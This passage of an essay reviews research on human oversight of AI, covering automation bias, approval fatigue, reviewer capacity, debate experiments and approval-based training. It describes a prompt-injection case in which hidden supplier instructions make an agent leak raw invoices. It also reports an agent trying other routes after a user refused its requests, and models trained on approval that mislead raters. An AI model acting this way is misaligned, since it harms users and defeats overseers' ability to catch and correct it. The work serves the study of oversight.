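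Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, not its prevention. The evidence suggests that a notice to overseers would do little to reduce the bias, though a provider might think it is enough to satisfy Article 14. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias, and in Kunar and Watson's experiment only a strong warning reduced over-reliance.

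The duty also falls on the provider, although the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many causes of automation bias. The deployer decides how many cases each person handles, how long they have and what happens to someone who often overrules the machine. The Act separately requires deployers to appoint competent overseers, but experience did not protect the radiologists in Taib and colleagues' study from false reassurance.

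Laux and Ruschemeier want courts and regulators to read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually make automation bias less likely. This would be hard to enforce, because one bad decision doesn't prove that an overseer relied too much on the machine, and for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that overcorrecting for automation bias can lead overseers to reject sound output and harm the people it concerns.

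### Approving an agent's actions

An agent that asks before it acts gives its user a chance to prevent harm, but users often give up that chance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

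*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions go ahead automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

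Switching off approval prompts is not always careless. The Decoder, a news site, reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9% of the time, compared with 5%). They may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems, which takes less effort but works only if they notice a problem before it causes damage.

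Better permission prompts can help users who read them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied harmful actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

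Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
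| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after adjustment the difference of 7.9 percentage points could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more).

These volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of the safe requests, whereas Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of all requests. If the volunteers had refused 3% of the safe requests and had been equally good at telling safe from unsafe, the signal detection model predicts that they would have caught about 27% of the unsafe requests instead of 45% with the short description, and 46% instead of 76% with the consequence spelled out. Unsafe requests are also much rarer in ordinary use, so the prevalence effect would lead real users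 to approve more.

Ordinary people can approve unwanted actions even when those actions are undisguised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let through 40% of these overreaching actions. An automated reviewer let through about 46%, a difference well within the study's uncertainty.

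A third group could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group did worst, letting through about 60% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they had approved 133. However, some may have been happy for the agent to do more than they had asked, in which case approving was not a mistake.

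The automated reviewer's mediocre result contrasts with Anthropic's test, in which the automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people blocked 13.6%. Together, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. A plausible reason for the contrast is that software can recognise a destructive command from the command itself, but can only infer whether a user would welcome an extra purchase or email.

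People may therefore contribute more by judging what an agent intends to do than by judging each command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may reject a good plan because they want something different, but knowing what they want is the kind of information that can help a person and a machine do better together than the machine alone.

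Refusing an action may not prevent its outcome. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent tried another approach and the practitioner could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit. A refusal protects the user only if the system also blocks other ways of doing the same thing.

### How many reviewers would it take?

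Even attentive reviewers can check only a limited number of items. A person who spends 5 minutes on each item and reviews for 6 hours a day can check 72. If an organisation's AI systems produced 10,000 items a day, that person could check 0.72% of them, and checking them all would take about 139 people.

If one of the 10,000 contains a severe fault, a reviewer who picks items at random has a 0.72% chance of picking it. If the reviewer recognises 60% of such faults, the chance of catching it is 0.43%. With one severe fault a day, the reviewer would catch one about every 230 working days. If the organisation doubled its output without hiring anyone, that interval would double.

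The same sample can measure common faults quite well. If 5% of items are faulty, a reviewer who recognises them all would find about 18 among the 360 items checked in a five-day week, enough to estimate the fault rate to within about 2 percentage points. A manager could use this estimate to decide whether to keep using the system, but the faulty items outside the sample would still reach users.

Reviewers could also work faster. The volunteers who saw the consequence spelled out took 33 seconds per request. At that pace, 16 people could handle 10,000 requests a day. But those volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and each made only 12 decisions, while a reviewer handling this volume would make 650 a day.

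Choosing items by risk is more promising. If software put half of the severe faults among the 72 items it rated most suspicious, a reviewer who recognised 60% of the faults in that group would catch 30% of all severe faults, about 70 times as many as with random sampling. The result would depend mainly on the software, and the reviewer would still need to check some items at random to find out what the software misses.

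Reviewing after the fact is also too late for irreversible actions, such as sending an email. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that oversight of such systems may become overloaded before people can intervene. An organisation can avoid this by making agents wait for approval, but then the agents can work no faster than the reviewers.

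### Judging answers one could not have produced

More reviewers would not help if none of them could recognise a wrong answer. Researchers who study scalable oversight hope to solve this problem by having AI help people check its work. In a method called debate, for example, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Proponents of debate expect true claims to be easier to defend than false ones, so a judge could reach the right answer without being an expert.

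In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of assistance. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants chose between two possible answers to each question, questioned a language model about it for as long as they liked, and could then change their answer. Participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

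Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answers. They gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, but the wrong answer to about 100 of the 576 it had got right.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others), but it did improve accuracy when the model was wrong. The second result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

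People are also worse at questioning a model than the 72 successes suggest. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants combined information from different questions, got the model to contradict itself, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

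In a second study, participants could research each question online but still did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and could spend about 20 minutes on each one, which comes to about 1,700 hours of research if everyone used the full time. All of them saw the AI's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and half also saw AI-written suggestions for what to look up. Those with the suggestions got 73% right and the others 74%. Research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

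In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants often answered from their own knowledge if they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and newer models have fewer such gaps.

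The re-analysis does not prove this explanation, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also doesn't explain the other half of Bowman and colleagues' results. On questions about a long text, participants again beat the model, but conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

Full debates have produced better results than these simple forms of assistance. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about a story they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between two models that could read it, and 60% of the time without help. The debaters could quote from the story, which gave the judges solid evidence to check. Judges of a medical or legal argument may have no comparable evidence.

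The same researchers also tested a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. When the adviser was more capable, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate. This suggests that the opponent is essential in a debate, because without one a more capable model is simply more persuasive.

In a broader set of tests by Kenton and colleagues (2024), debate showed no consistent overall advantage over an adviser that chose its own answer. Debate helped when the model under review was wrong and hurt when that model was right. The judges in those tests were weaker language models, so people might do better or worse. The evidence that debate helps human judges is therefore narrow relative to the hopes for the method. Recchia and colleagues' negative results do not refute debate, however, because their participants read only one argument for each side,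 without rebuttals.

### Training a model on the judge's approval

When companies train a model on human ratings, the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. This makes the model more useful if raters can recognise the best answer, but if they can't, the training can also reward answers that only look right.

A simple example shows why ratings alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose that a model answers 75% of questions correctly, and that raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They approve 80% of answers overall. Training then raises this to 85%, which can happen in very different ways:

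| | Correct answers | Raters approve, of wrong answers | Raters approve, overall | Wrong, of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 50% | 80% | 16% |
| Model becomes more accurate | 87.5% | 50% | 85% | 7% |
| Model becomes more convincing | 75% | 70% | 85% | 21% |

A company that looked only at approval would see the same improvement in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it would need questions whose answers were known, but not to the raters.

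Experiments have found that training models on approval from people with limited time can lead evaluators to accept more answers, even though the models give no more correct ones. Evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. This can happen without anyone instructing a model to mislead people, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others and training on approval makes those more common.

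The risk that human ratings will make models less reliable is greatest where raters find correctness hard to check, because people there are also least able to notice that anything has gone wrong. Raters may be quite good at judging tone, clarity and whether an answer follows instructions, and companies can use automatic tests for code or mathematics.

### How far do results from other fields carry over?

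Radiology provides the best measurements of how experts respond to machine errors, but its results probably overstate how well people can oversee general-purpose AI. Hospitals can find what radiologists miss by checking their readings against ground truth, and radiologists have trained for years on a narrow set of questions. Someone overseeing a general-purpose agent may have to judge a contract and a database command on the same day.

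The machine's errors are different too. Developers usually train cancer-detection software to match known diagnoses, not to win the radiologist's approval. Its mistakes may mislead the radiologist, but it wasn't trained in a way that favors misleading mistakes. A model trained on human ratings may make mistakes that people like its raters find unusually convincing. Attackers can also design errors to pass inspection, as with the invoices hidden in report.csv.

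In other respects, the radiology evidence may overstate how hard oversight is. Taib and colleagues filled their test with cases the AI got wrong, and readers could not question the software or test its answer. A programmer can run an agent's code, ask for a simpler version or undo the change, and a computer can check a formal proof. Users also know what they asked an agent to do, while a radiologist doesn't know beforehand whether a patient has cancer.

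The percentages from radiology are a poor guide to other kinds of oversight, but the prevalence effect and automation bias are likely to matter more widely, because researchers have found both in several kinds of task. The finding that radiologists stay accurate for two hours is weak evidence about how people handle permission prompts, because reading scans is a radiologist's main task, while a prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else.

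Drug discovery and materials science are better comparisons for work whose quality takes months to establish, such as AI research or long-term plans. Like chemists, people who oversee such work may rarely learn whether they were wrong to reject a proposal. If they stop doing the work themselves, they may also lose some of the skill they need to judge it, though the evidence for this among experts is still weak.

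### Is it still worth having a human judge?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight most of the policies expect. In his view, such rules give a false sense of security, legitimise flawed systems that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and let the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the damage. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit their case to public review.

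The measurements support his claim about people's abilities more clearly than his claim about legitimacy. They show that overseers often miss errors, but they don't show that officials approve worse systems because they expect an overseer to catch the errors. The second claim is plausible, and one can test it for a particular agency by asking whether it would still use the system if its reviewers caught, say, 14% of serious errors. If it wouldn't, the case for using the system depends on the reviewers' ability to catch errors, which someone should measure first.

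Defenders of human oversight value it for more than catching individual errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as part of the infrastructure for safety and accountability. They want some people to check single outputs, others who can redesign the system to monitor it over weeks, and others to enforce legal duties. For example, a senior radiologist might audit a sample of diagnoses while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy.

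This answers part of Green's case well. A person who would miss most individual errors can still notice that complaints have doubled and switch the system off. Stopping a system requires far less attention than approving its every action, so the capacity problem is much smaller. But being able to stop the system helps only when harm becomes visible in time for someone to limit it.

Accountability also depends on what the person can do. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A reviewer who has to check 10,000 items alone in six hours is in that position, with about two seconds for each item. If something goes wrong, the reviewer's name is on the approval, although the manager who set the workload had more influence over the outcome.

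Green and the defenders of oversight therefore disagree more about what should happen when oversight is weak than about what people can do. Gaube and colleagues want to design better oversight around the overseer's abilities, time and authority. Green puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. These positions are compatible if the organisation must test its overseers under realistic conditions before relying on them.

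Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. A standard could, for example, require a company to test its overseers by planting known errors at a realistic rate and workload, and to report how many errors they catch and how much sound output they reject.
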